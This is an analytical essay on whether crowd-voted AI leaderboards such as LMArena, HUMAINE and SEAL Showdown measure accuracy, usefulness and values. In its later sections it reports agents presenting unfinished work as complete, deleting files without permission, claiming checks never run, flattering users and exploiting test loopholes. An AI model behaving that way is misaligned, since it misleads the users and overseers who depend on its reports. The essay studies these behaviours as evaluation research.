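Voters can honestly prefer a wrong answer, because Arena doesn't ask them to look anything up. According to Zilinskas and colleagues, the French government's arena describes its ranking as a measure of preference, not of accuracy or technical ability. LMArena makes the stronger claim that it measures how useful AI really is, which needs evidence from outside the votes.

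### The fact-check of 2024

The platform's founders looked for such evidence early on. For their 2024 paper, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues drew a random sample of 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo and a weaker model, either Llama 2 13B or GPT-3.5 Turbo. Graduate students at Berkeley, whom the paper calls experts, read the prompts and answers without knowing which model wrote which answer. They checked the answers against search engines and other sources, then chose a winner. Each battle took them three to five minutes.

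Arena's voters agreed with these experts in 73% to 83% of battles, and the two experts agreed with each other in 79% to 90%. The researchers attribute most of the disagreement between the experts to prompts with no single right answer. They attribute the gap of 5 to 10 points between the two agreement rates mostly to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors, and conclude that the votes are of decent quality.

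These percentages look less impressive beside what chance would produce. GPT-4 Turbo was so much stronger than its opponents that nearly everyone usually picked it, and two people who both usually pick the same model will often agree even if they never notice the same things. Voters chose GPT-4 Turbo over Llama 2 13B 81.2% of the time, and the first expert chose it 89.4% of the time. If every vote picked a winner, unrelated choices at those rates would agree in

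0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106 = 0.746

or 74.6% of battles.

| Who is compared | Llama 2 13B battles: actual agreement | By chance | GPT-3.5 Turbo battles: actual agreement | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters and expert 1 | 72.8% | 74.6% | 73.8% | 67.1% |
| Voters and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73.0% | 83.1% | 70.7% |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79.1% | 79.4% | 75.6% |

In one case the voters agreed with an expert slightly less often than chance would predict, and in the other three they beat chance by 5 to 12 points. Ties would lower the chance figures somewhat. The sample is also small. Even if all 160 battles counted towards every percentage, each would be uncertain by about 5 to 7 points either way. The test is therefore weak evidence of whether a voter judges a particular battle as a fact-checker would.

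The comparison between voters and experts is better evidence about rankings. Both groups put GPT-4 Turbo well ahead, and the experts put it further ahead than the voters did, as would happen if voters were careless but unbiased. Suppose a fact-checker would prefer the stronger model in 88% of battles, and voters reverse the fact-checker's choice in a random tenth of battles. The stronger model then wins 0.88 × 0.9 + 0.12 × 0.1, or 80.4%. Its lead is smaller but it still ranks first, and with enough votes the noise hardly affects the ranking.

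Voters' mistakes are more harmful when they consistently favor one model, for example because its wrong answers are more fluent. Two match-ups with an obvious favorite can't reveal such a bias. It would matter much more at the top of today's leaderboard, where the models are nearly equal.

### Factual errors and empty citations

In *Style Over Substance* (2023), Wu and Aji looked for a consistent bias by having people compare answers that had deliberately been made too short or given grammatical or factual errors. The answers with factual errors got better ratings than the short or ungrammatical ones. When Wu and Aji then asked for separate ratings of accuracy and other qualities, language models became better judges of accuracy, but the crowd workers' ratings did not significantly improve. This suggests that the crowd workers had missed many of the errors rather than noticing and forgiving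 them.

Those raters were judging answers to other people's questions. Arena's voters choose their own, and some know the subject well while others don't. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) has examples of both. It fact-checked 50 conversations and found factual claims in only 12 of the responses, since most people had asked for recommendations, emotional support or views on politics and morals. Nine of the 12 contained at least one error. Most errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented books attributed to real authors, and two users picked the option with the most mistakes. An expert on Italian comics kept testing the model until it made something up.

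*Search Arena* (2025) studied votes on answers from models that search the web and sorted their citations by whether the source supported the claim beside it. Irrelevant citations won votes almost as well as supporting ones, with regression coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29, even though voters who didn't know the subject could follow the citations to check the claims. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect on votes.

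Researchers seem harder to impress than Arena's voters. *SciArena* (2025), an arena for questions about scientific literature, found that its expert voters clearly preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations, and that length influenced them about half as much as it influenced Arena's voters. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed 12,249 of these comparisons, made by 102 researchers with access to the cited papers. With length and content held equal, increasing the number of citations by one standard deviation lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while drawing on a wider variety of sources raised it by 1.8. In a second set of 169 comparisons, people who had or were studying for doctorates penalized answers whose citation numbers didn't match the reference list.

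The two arenas differ in their questions as well as in expertise, and the effects Hou and colleagues found are small. But the contrast is what one would expect if voters rely on visible signs of reliability when they can't judge, or don't check, the substance.

### Arena's factuality ranking

Arena accepts that voters can miss errors. On 14 July 2026 it introduced an optional version of its text and search leaderboards that combines votes with automated fact-checking. Arena draws a random sample of battles and splits each answer into individual claims. It keeps objective claims that someone could check on the web, such as a president's age, and drops others, such as the claim that the president is doing a good job. A group of AI search agents then estimates the probability that each remaining claim is true.

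The answer with the higher average probability wins the factuality comparison, and a larger difference counts as a stronger win. If only one answer makes checkable claims, that answer ties if the claims are mostly true and loses if they are mostly false. If neither answer makes a checkable claim, only the vote counts.

Arena then fits one score per model to both kinds of result, choosing the scores that minimize

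total penalty = 0.75 × misfit to votes + 0.25 × misfit to factuality results

plus a small technical term that keeps the fit stable. For closely matched models, the combined score is roughly three quarters of the preference score plus one quarter of the factuality score. A model 29 points behind in preference, the gap between first and twelfth place in late November 2026, would need to be about 87 points ahead in factuality to draw level. That means winning about 62% of factuality comparisons against the leader.

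The first release covered about 130,000 text battles and 40,000 search battles, which together contained more than 2 million claims. At least one answer contained a checkable claim in 76% of the text battles. That is far more than 12 responses in 50, partly because Arena looks at two answers per battle and counts details such as a software function's default setting as claims.

Arena's checker rated 87% of claims in text battles as true. The average answer made about five claims, so if errors were independent, about half of such answers would contain at least one (0.87^5 ≈ 0.50). Errors probably cluster in difficult answers, which would make the real share lower. Still, voters must often be choosing between two answers that each contain a mistake.

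Giving more weight to factuality lowers the scores of most models voters like best. OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models rise or stay level, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fall or stay level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 drop sharply. Most open models fall too, with Mistral Medium 3.5 among the exceptions.

Across all models, Arena found only a weak positive correlation between preference and factuality scores. Preference scores have risen over time at nearly every provider, but OpenAI was the only one whose factuality scores also rose steadily. In July, Google's most factual models were still the older Gemini 2.5 series. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, remained Anthropic's most factual Opus model until version 4.8. The factuality score of xAI's Grok fell with version 4.1 and then recovered, but Grok 4.3, one of the more accurate versions,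 was far less popular with voters.

This is the most direct evidence that a rising Arena score doesn't imply greater accuracy, but it doesn't show that voters reward falsehood. A model that states many specific facts gives people more to use and the checker more to reject, which can raise its Arena score and lower its accuracy score. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found a similar trade-off in persuasion. Telling models to fill their arguments with information was the most effective way to make them persuasive, but it also made their claims less accurate.

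The averaging adds to this effect. An answer with nine true claims and one false one loses the factuality comparison to an answer with a single true claim, even if the false claim is trivial and the nine true ones are what the user needed. Arena admits in *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* that its checking is "very pedantic" and that most people would prefer the fuller answer unless the stakes were extremely high. It therefore gives factuality only a quarter of the weight, which is a compromise between two goals rather than a value determined by the data. Readers can switch the factuality ranking on, but they can't change the weight.

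### How far to trust the checker

The ranking depends on the accuracy of the agents that check the claims. Arena calibrates their probabilities on claims with verified labels, so about 70% of the claims they rate as 70% likely to be true should be true. Its launch post gives no error rate. Even a small error rate would matter, because most claims are true. Suppose 870 of 1,000 claims are true, and the agents wrongly reject 5% of those and correctly reject 80% of the false ones. They would then reject about 44 true claims and 104 false ones, so nearly 30% of their rejections would be wrong.

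Automated checking can agree well with professional judgment. The study of political persuasion also used it, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. That still leaves about 30% of the variation in the professionals' ratings unexplained, and political claims may be easier or harder to check than the mixture on Arena.

As with votes, averaging over 130,000 battles largely cancels out random errors but not errors that consistently favor some models. Arena defines a fact as something that credible online sources support. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* found models repeating "zombie statistics", false figures that survive even in reputable reference works such as the Encyclopaedia Britannica. A checker that searches the web could easily approve these figures. It could also reject a correct answer about a specialized subject that few websites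 cover, which would hurt the models that handle such questions best.

The checker may also share mistaken beliefs with the models it checks. Arena reported in September 2026 that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. Checking one claim against search results leaves less room for favoritism than picking the better of two answers, but Arena's description of the checker doesn't name the models that run it. Publishing a few thousand checked claims with independent human verdicts, broken down by provider, would show whether the checker's error rate differs between providers.

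### Preferred before use, helpful in use

A correct answer can still be unhelpful. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can tell in advance which answer will help them. They gave 126 people 300 math and trivia questions, each with two step-by-step plans written by a language model. People first said which plan they expected to be more helpful, then followed one of the two, picked at random, using a calculator or a web search. The researchers counted a plan as more helpful if it led people to the right answer more reliably and faster, after adjusting for each person's skill.

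The plan that most people preferred was the more helpful one for 52% of math questions and 56% of trivia questions, compared with 50% expected by chance. OpenAI's GPT-4o, used as a judge, picked the more helpful plan for 59% of math questions and 56% of trivia questions.

For one trivia question about the film-maker Andrew Stanton's notable works, people preferred a plan that told them to find the "biggest box office hit" over one that asked for "major films". Several typed the phrase into the search tool and landed on the page for the wrong film. Of those who used this plan, 67% got the answer right, compared with 100% of those who used the other. For a math question, everybody chose a tidy-looking plan that produced a wrong answer. The alternative was correct but ended with an unnecessary instruction to round the result.

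The figures of 52% and 56% exaggerate how badly people judged. The study recorded 4,388 attempts on 600 plans, about seven per plan, which is too few to be sure which plan in a pair was better. If one plan works 80% of the time and the other 70%, seven attempts at each would put the better plan ahead only about two thirds of the time, counting half of the draws as wins. Speed gives some further evidence of which plan was better, but even a perfect judge would have scored well below 100%.

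Balepur and colleagues assigned plans at random, so they could also compare people who got the plan they had chosen with people who got the other one, without deciding which plan was better. The two groups rarely differed in accuracy or speed, so people weren't choosing plans that suited them personally but failed for others.

How much of this applies to Arena depends on the prompt. People mostly just read a joke or a wedding note, so Arena voters have already used it by the time they vote. The faults in a repair guide, a study plan or a piece of code appear only when someone tries it, and Arena voters can vote before doing so. The plans being compared were also deliberately different routes to the same answer. People might be better at telling a good answer from a poor one, which is a more common choice on Arena because it has hundreds of models.

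### What people do with an agent's work

In June 2026, Arena launched a ranking of AI agents based on sessions in Agent Mode, where a user gives one agent a task, such as building a website or analyzing a file, and may work with it for hundreds of turns. Arena picks the agent's main model at random and doesn't reveal it. Because there is no second answer to compare, Arena scores what happens in the session. It used five signals at launch and has since revised them.

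| Signal at launch | What it measured in June | Position in November |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on "approve" or "disapprove" for the task | Renamed "task completion" |
| Praise vs. complaint | Whether praise outnumbered complaints in the user's messages | Still in use |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepted the fix after correcting the agent | Now also credits getting things right the first time |
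| Bash recovery | How many tries the agent needed after a failed computer command | Now measures failures per command |
| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent tried to use a tool that didn't exist | No longer among the four listed signals |

For each signal, a model's score is

net improvement = average result with this model − average result across all models

and the headline figure is the average over the signals. Random assignment makes this a fair comparison, since no model gets easier tasks or more patient users except by luck. On 13 August 2026, after 1.79 million sessions with 49 models, Arena (2026) put Claude Opus 5 at +12.19%, at a cost of $1.78 per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol at +10.86% for $1.38. These percentages combine several different measures, so +12% doesn't mean that users finished 12% more tasks.

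Choosing a good signal was difficult. The original steerability score measured only what happened after a user corrected the agent. A model that made 40 mistakes and fixed 28 when corrected would score 70%, while one that made 10 and fixed 6 would score 60%, even though the first left three times as many mistakes unfixed. Arena changed the calculation on 30 September because the newest models needed fewer corrections and got no credit for it. The measure of failed commands had a similar flaw, since it ignored sessions in which nothing went wrong. It also relied on simple rules that misclassified some correct tests and empty searches as failures. A language model now makes that judgment, so the reliability of automated judges is again in question.

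Of the four signals that Arena listed in November, only the one for failed commands comes from the computer the agent is working on. The other three still depend on the user's opinion. That opinion is better informed than a vote on two fresh answers, because the user has seen the website load or the program crash. But users can approve work that has faults they haven't found. Arena noticed that agents sometimes present unfinished work as complete, which it calls "bluffing". Users who don't notice the bluff may approve the work just as they would a finished job. Arena now tracks such false claims in its separate Alignment Index.

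Missing feedback is another weakness. If people who are fed up with a model close the page, its worst sessions may produce no negative feedback. Random assignment doesn't solve this, because it balances who starts a task but not who stays to rate it. Arena also sometimes switches to another model when a response is about to break the session, which could reduce the penalty for an unreliable model.

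Fixed tests use a program instead of users' opinions to check whether an agent reached its goal. Votes on chat answers can agree fairly well with fixed benchmarks, as they did in the French arena. For agents that operate a computer, however, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Agent Arena*, report that fixed benchmarks differ substantially from evaluations based on what real users ask for. They blame the benchmarks, which cover few kinds of work and may have leaked into training data. The disagreement alone doesn't show which is at fault, since users may misjudge results that a program would check correctly, and a benchmark covers only the tasks its designers thought to include.

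## Whether votes track values

A vote records a momentary choice, which can go against the voter's values even if they have checked every fact in both answers and tried both out. A person's values are the standards they would stand by on reflection, and these cover how an answer affects other people as well as the person asking. Suppose a man asks whether he was right to shout at his sister, who has no vote on the answers. He may prefer the answer that takes his side, even though he believes a good adviser would have asked how she felt.

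### Choices as evidence of values

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, an approach known as revealed preference. It offers a reasonable defence of Arena, because people can easily claim values they don't act on. Someone who claims to want blunt criticism but always votes for praise may be wrong about what they want. Arena's voters have no interviewer to impress, and they judge answers to their own questions. If someone repeatedly picks the honest answer over the pleasant one, that is some evidence that they value honesty.

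In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and colleagues (2024) dispute the general approach, arguing that people form preferences in a particular situation by drawing on several values at once, so a choice is only partial evidence of the values behind it. A ranking of answers also loses the content of ideas such as kindness or honesty. For example, two voters may pick the same reply, one because it is candid and the other because it is short. Some values may also have no common scale, and Arena's tie button doesn't distinguish a voter who can't rank a tactful answer against a frank one from a voter who is indifferent between them.

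Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead hold an AI system to standards suited to its role, negotiated by the people it affects. People judge accountants in roughly this way, by professional standards and not only by whether the client is happy, since a client may be happy with a false tax return. People disagree about standards too, and may end up voting on them. But they would be voting on a general rule, after some discussion, and people other than the client could take part.

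Preferences can also change within a single session. Arena found that most people who use its agents begin by handing over a whole job. After the first response, they take back control far more often than they hand over more of it. How much freedom users want an agent to have therefore depends on the point in the session.

### A small gain for most, a large loss for some

Votes can mislead even if every voter knows what they value. Suppose 100 people ask how to fill in a tax form. Answer A is terse and full of technical terms, while answer B explains the terms. Sixty of the people already know the terms and slightly prefer A because it saves them a minute. The other forty can't follow A and would make mistakes on the form. A wins by 60 votes to 40, a 70-point lead on Arena's scale.

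If A is worth one unit more than B to each of the sixty and ten units less to each of the forty, the group is 340 units worse off with A. These units are invented, and philosophers and economists have long disagreed about whether anyone can weigh one person's loss against another's gain. But votes don't support even a rough comparison, because a person who barely prefers A and a person who badly needs B each cast one vote.

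Strength of feeling can still affect the result indirectly, since people with a slight preference tend to choose less consistently. If each of the sixty picks A only 55% of the time, and each of the forty picks it 1% of the time, A's expected share of the votes is

0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.334

and B wins easily. A comes out ahead only if the sixty choose it more than about 83% of the time. The danger is therefore greatest when the majority's small advantage is easy to see, as it is with a shorter answer or a neater layout.

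### One score for people with different aims

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analyzed the general case of fitting a single set of scores to the choices of people who want different things. They call anything that affects a choice but is missing from the data, such as the voter's income or aims, "hidden context". They proved that if all pairs are compared equally often, the fitted scores put the options in the same order as a Borda count, in which each voter ranks all the options and an option earns one point for every rival ranked below it.

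The reason lies in how the Bradley–Terry model fits the votes. At the best fit, each option satisfies

sum of its predicted win rates against all rivals = sum of its actual win rates against them

A higher strength raises an option's predicted win rate against every other option, so the option with more total wins must get the higher strength. An option's total wins equal its average Borda score across voters.

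Suppose the tax question gets a third answer, C, which explains the terms less clearly than B. The sixty experts rank the answers A, B, C, and the forty others rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now comes first, although 60% of people still prefer A to B. This happens to suit the 40% who prefer B, but a third answer that everyone ranked just below A would have the opposite effect, raising A's average to 80% and leaving B's at 40%. Neither third answer changes what anyone gains or loses from A or B, so a Borda count doesn't measure strength of feeling either.

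Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm with a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which is slightly better for most users and much worse for those who need it. The researchers propose estimating a range of scores for each answer. A wide range can mean that people disagree for reasons missing from the data.

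The method was tested on comparisons in which some people had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture sometimes favored harmful replies to prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Judging each reply by the lower end of its range of estimated scores made this less common. A developer could use the same method on Arena's votes, but would have to make a value judgment about how much weight to give the worst-served users.

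### How refusals fare

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, who founded the platform, acknowledged in 2024 that their study focused on helpfulness and overlooked safety. They said a parallel way of evaluating safety was both possible and necessary. Jung and colleagues, summarizing later research, wrote that preference-based evaluation favors perceived helpfulness and only weakly constrains honesty and safety.

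Refusals are a direct test, because a model that declines a request on ethical grounds puts another value ahead of helpfulness. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, studied nearly 50,000 Arena battles. He used a program trained on hand-labeled examples to separate ethical refusals from technical ones, where the model lacks the ability to do what the user asked. Ethical refusals won much less often than ordinary answers, and less often than technical refusals. The penalty was smaller when the request was highly sensitive, such as one involving illegal content, and when the model explained its refusal in detail.

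Some of this penalty is deserved. A model that won't help a novelist describe a burglary has failed at a harmless task, and the novelist is right to vote against it. The smaller penalty for refusing sensitive requests suggests that voters consider the reason for a refusal. But only the person who made the request votes on the refusal. If someone asks for help harassing a former partner, the partner can't vote, even though they have more at stake than the voter.

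Even rare refusals can affect a close ranking. In the platform's early data, an automated moderation tool flagged 3% of requests as unsafe. Suppose a model refuses all of these while its rivals answer them, and each refusal cuts its chance of winning from 50% to 10%. Its overall win rate would fall to 48.8%, which would lower its rating by about 8 points, slightly more than the gap between the top two models on the text board in late November 2026. The 10% is an assumption, and the real loss would be smaller if rivals refused the same requests or if Arena excluded flagged battles.

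Using an AI judge would replace the voters' standard with another one. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), Pasch had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge Arena battles and found that both rated ethical refusals considerably more favorably than users had. That might be because their judgments take into account people other than the user, or because their developers trained them to refuse similar requests.

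### Flattery and agreement

People also reward answers that agree with them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) analyzed comparisons people had made to help train Anthropic's models, and found that whether an answer matched the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. In a separate test on common misconceptions, people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that endorsed the user's mistake to one that corrected it.

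This isn't quite proof that people like being flattered, because someone who holds a view will tend to think an answer that shares it is more accurate, and will often be right. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Cheng, Lee, Khadpe and colleagues, provides stronger evidence by measuring both how people rated flattery and how it affected them. It first found that eleven models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

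The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom talked to a chatbot about a real conflict in their own lives. Those who got flattering answers became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the chatbot more, and were more willing to use it again. The experiments measured what participants intended to do, not whether they later apologized. Participants also didn't choose between flattering and frank answers side by side, as they might on Arena, where the contrast could make flattery easier to notice. Still, a leaderboard would record the higher ratings but not the reduced willingness to repair the relationship.

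A model can also sound firm but still be agreeable. Arena reports that its agents sometimes push back against users but usually give way when the user persists, which it calls "bluster". Most chat battles last only a turn or two, so a voter could easily mistake bluster for independence.

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later, after users complained that the model praised almost anything they told it. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the new version also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

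OpenAI blamed feedback from its own product, not Arena votes, so the episode shows a general risk of training on quick approval. Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update based on the favorable results.

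### The Alignment Index

On 8 October 2026 Arena launched the Alignment Index, a ranking of AI agents that doesn't rely on people voting for the answer they prefer. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, it measures three kinds of failure: taking actions the user never authorized, crediting a fact or statement to a source it didn't come from (false attribution), and falsely reporting that a task is finished (deceptive completion). The first edition compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions of real work. Arena found that newer generations did better, but that even leading models deleted files without permission and claimed to have made checks they never performed.

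The index can count false claims that users never noticed, because a session leaves a record of what the agent did. It also largely avoids the problem that people have different aims, since hardly anyone wants an assistant that invents test results. In this respect the index is closer to the role-based standards that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose than to a vote.

Unauthorized actions are harder to judge. Many users start by telling an agent to work on its own and set limits only later, so people reading the conversation may disagree about whether the user allowed it to delete an old folder. The index also covers only part of what people value. Arena describes it as measuring how well models "act in line with human intent", and an agent that builds a website for a fraudster commits none of the three failures if it follows instructions and is honest with the user.

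Serious failures may also be too rare to measure well. If the sessions were evenly divided, each model had about 3,300. A failure that occurs in 1% of sessions would then appear about 33 times, and the measured rate could easily range from 0.7% to 1.3% by chance. A failure that occurs in 1 in 10,000 sessions would have less than a 30% chance of appearing at all.

### Does the order match people's preferences?

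Arena named GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest scorers. Several OpenAI models led the preliminary ranking, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*. Claude Fable 5 had been first on the text board a month earlier, which suggests a different order, but the two lists don't match closely enough for a proper comparison. Arena's log had no text ranking for GPT-6.1 Sol by 26 October, and it has no entry for Gemini 4 Carbon, which led the text board in November.

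Arena's other agent rankings are a closer comparison because they cover the same kind of work and depend heavily on user approval. Arena scored Claude Opus 5.5 at +20.35% on its overall agent ranking and GPT-6.1 Sol at +13.72%. On 22 November, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5.5 second and GPT-6.1 Sol 13th. OpenAI's lead on alignment therefore doesn't simply reflect greater satisfaction with its agents. But GPT-6.1 Sol had joined the agent leaderboard only six days before the Alignment Index appeared, so its alignment score may rest on relatively few sessions.

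Tests from outside Arena also show that a preference score is a poor guide to this kind of behavior. In a listing from before the index, Arena gave Claude Fable 5 a text score of 1506 and Gemini 3.8 Flash 1493, a gap that gives the Claude model a 51.9% chance of winning a battle. The AI safety company Gray Swan measured how often agents exploit loopholes to score well without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports Gray Swan's rates as 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, a later version of the Claude model. People who vote on chat answers almost never see an agent cheat, so they could hardly have taken this into account.

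The alignment tests also conflict with each other. Grok 4.7 is among the best on Arena's index but exploited loopholes 50.9% of the time in Gray Swan's test. On CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Grok had a 78% probability of cheating and Claude Opus 5.5 only 11%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Muse Spark 1.3 was second best at 39%, so any OpenAI model in that comparison must have scored 39% or higher. But OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate in Gray Swan's test, at 0.8%.

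Much of this is probably because the tests measure different things. Gray Swan and the Center for AI Safety look for shortcuts and loopholes, while most Arena tasks may do little to reward cheating. A model could behave well in ordinary sessions but badly when a task rewards cheating, so a buyer would want to know about both.

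## Panels sampled by demographic group

To find out whether the wider public would rank the models as Arena's voters do, researchers have to ask people whose backgrounds they know.

### Quotas and reweighting

Researchers can correct an unbalanced mix of raters by setting quotas for how many to recruit from each demographic group, which produces a stratified panel. They can also reweight the votes after collecting them, so that each group's influence matches its share of the population.

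Suppose 80% of voters belong to a group that prefers model A to model B by 60 to 40, everyone else prefers B by the same margin, and the first group is only 30% of the population. Reweighting turns A's win into a loss:

before: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%

after: 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 40% = 46%

Reweighting makes the result less precise. In this example, each vote from the first group counts as 0.3/0.8, or 0.375 of a vote, and each vote from the second counts as 0.7/0.2, or 3.5 votes, so a fifth of the voters have 70% of the influence. The usual way to measure the loss is to square the sum of the weights and divide by the sum of their squares, which shows that 1,000 of these votes give about as much precision as 390 from a sample that already matched the population. Quotas avoid the loss, but someone has to find the missing raters and usually pay them.

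Both methods depend on participants resembling the rest of their group. A pensioner who tests chatbots for fun may vote more like a young programmer than like other pensioners. In that case, counting the pensioner's vote 3.5 times would not bring the result closer to what pensioners want.

### HUMAINE

Prolific, a company that recruits paid research participants, runs a leaderboard called HUMAINE that uses both quotas and reweighting. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes its first edition, in which 23,404 people in the US and UK compared 28 models. The quotas covered 22 groups: three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political affiliations in the US and five in the UK. Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons.

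Participants picked their own topic and sent every message to two anonymous models at once. Each conversation had to last at least three turns, and the median was six, compared with an average of 1.3 in Arena's early data. An AI monitor warned people who typed single words or pasted the same message repeatedly. Prolific removed anyone who got three warnings, less than 1.6% of the sample.

At the end, participants chose a winner or a tie on five questions. Four were about task performance and reasoning, communication style, how smoothly the model adapted to the conversation, and trust, ethics and safety, and the fifth was about which model won overall. The four specific questions came from a pilot study in which 514 Americans rated models on 30 qualities. Their ratings were so closely correlated that some qualities, such as effectiveness and reasoning, were statistically indistinguishable.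 People may be forming one general impression of a model and rating several qualities by it, in which case the five rankings contain less separate information than they appear to.

To turn the answers into scores, Petrova and colleagues used an extension of the Bradley–Terry model that treats a tie as a separate outcome:

P(A wins) = e^d / (e^d + e^(−d) + t)

P(tie) = t / (e^d + e^(−d) + t)

Here d is A's advantage over B for a particular rater, and t reflects how readily people call a tie on that question. Every model has a general strength, plus adjustments for the rater's age group, ethnicity and politics. The fit estimates these together and pulls an adjustment towards zero when there is little evidence for it. The researchers then average each model's adjustments according to the groups' shares of the population and add the result to its general strength. They describe these shares as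 census data, but neither country's census has a question about party, so the political shares must come from some other estimate.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. DeepSeek V3 was second, followed by a close group that included Mistral's Magistral Medium and two Grok models. Some models did much better on one question than another. Grok 3 was second for task performance and eighth for communication style, while Magistral Medium was second for adaptability and 12th for trust.

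Participants called a tie in only 10% of comparisons when choosing an overall winner, but in 65% when judging trust, ethics and safety. The study covered about 24,000 conversations, so participants preferred one model on trust in roughly 8,400, compared with 21,600 for the overall winner. The models may be about equally trustworthy. Petrova and colleagues also suspect that open-ended chats seldom reveal these qualities, and they recommend testing them in specially designed situations. That seems right, since 71.5% of the conversations were requests for information. Someone asking about football has little chance to learn whether a model would deceive them, and a more representative panel wouldn't change that.

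### Which traits divide raters

Age divided the raters most. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Among Americans, Magistral Medium ranked first with people aged 18 to 34 but fifth with those aged 55 and over. Among Britons, it ranked second and tenth with the same age groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first with the older groups in both countries.

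Older people also chose ties more often. The share of ties rose from 9.7% in the youngest group to 12.5% in the oldest for overall winner, and from 32% to 39% for task performance. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the qualities that set models apart for younger people are less noticeable to older people.

Some of these shifts in rank are noise. Each group made about 2,200 comparisons across 28 models, so each model appears in only about 130 to 190 comparisons per group. A score based on those votes alone would have a margin of error of 50 to 60 points on Arena's scale. HUMAINE narrows the margin by also using votes from the other groups, but models with similar scores can still change places by chance. Noise does not explain the effect of age well, because age moved ranks about twice as far as ethnicity did in groups of similar size.

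The statistical model behind the scores also assumes that the effects of age, ethnicity and politics add up. For a young Republican, for example, it adds the adjustment for young people to the adjustment for Republicans. The researchers tested this assumption on tie rates and found that particular combinations of traits explained between 7% and 50% of the variation between groups. The highest figure was for politics and ethnicity in the UK, where one combination had only 26 observations. Because tie rates measure how decisive people are, the test is only indirect evidence about which models they prefer. The quotas did not cover sex, education or income.

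### Panels in more countries

For the earlier *PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,500 people from 75 countries about themselves and what they wanted from AI. They then recorded 8,011 of the participants' conversations with 21 models, along with scores for the competing answers. Each score can be linked to a detailed profile of the person who gave it. PRISM steered many conversations towards values and controversial subjects, where disagreement was most likely, while HUMAINE let participants choose any subject. PRISM averaged only 20 participants per country, far too few for a separate ranking in most countries.

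In *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models did. Voters can't express a preference for something that neither answer offers. The researchers therefore prompted a model to write deliberately different answers, and used this method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of almost 200,000 comparisons.

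This finding matters for any panel that compares unmodified models. If two chatbots answer a political question with the same caution, conservatives and progressives may both choose the one with the clearer layout. The effect of politics in HUMAINE could be small partly because the models are similar.

### SEAL Showdown

Scale AI's leaderboard, SEAL Showdown, lets readers filter the ranking by voters' country, education, age or language. It has no demographic quotas and doesn't reweight votes.

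The voters come from Outlier, Scale AI's platform for people who do paid work on AI training data. They get a free chat app with many leading models and use it for their own purposes. Each comparison is between the model they are using and a hidden opponent, and they can decline before seeing either answer. A Scale AI product manager told Bloomberg that voting is unpaid and that contributors see the free access as a perk (*Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025)).

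The technical report from Scale AI describes its voters more fully than Arena has ever described its own. Of Scale AI's voters, 32% came from Asia, 25% from North America and 20% from Europe. Their median age was 31, and only 7.4% were 55 or older. The report classes 57% as having an advanced or professional degree, but its "professional" category includes people with a bachelor's degree and a professional job. Each verified person may have only one account, and people with fewer than 20 battles cast 95% of the votes, so a few frequent voters can't dominate the ranking. But the voters are much younger and better educated than the public, and the overall ranking reflects the preferences of that group.

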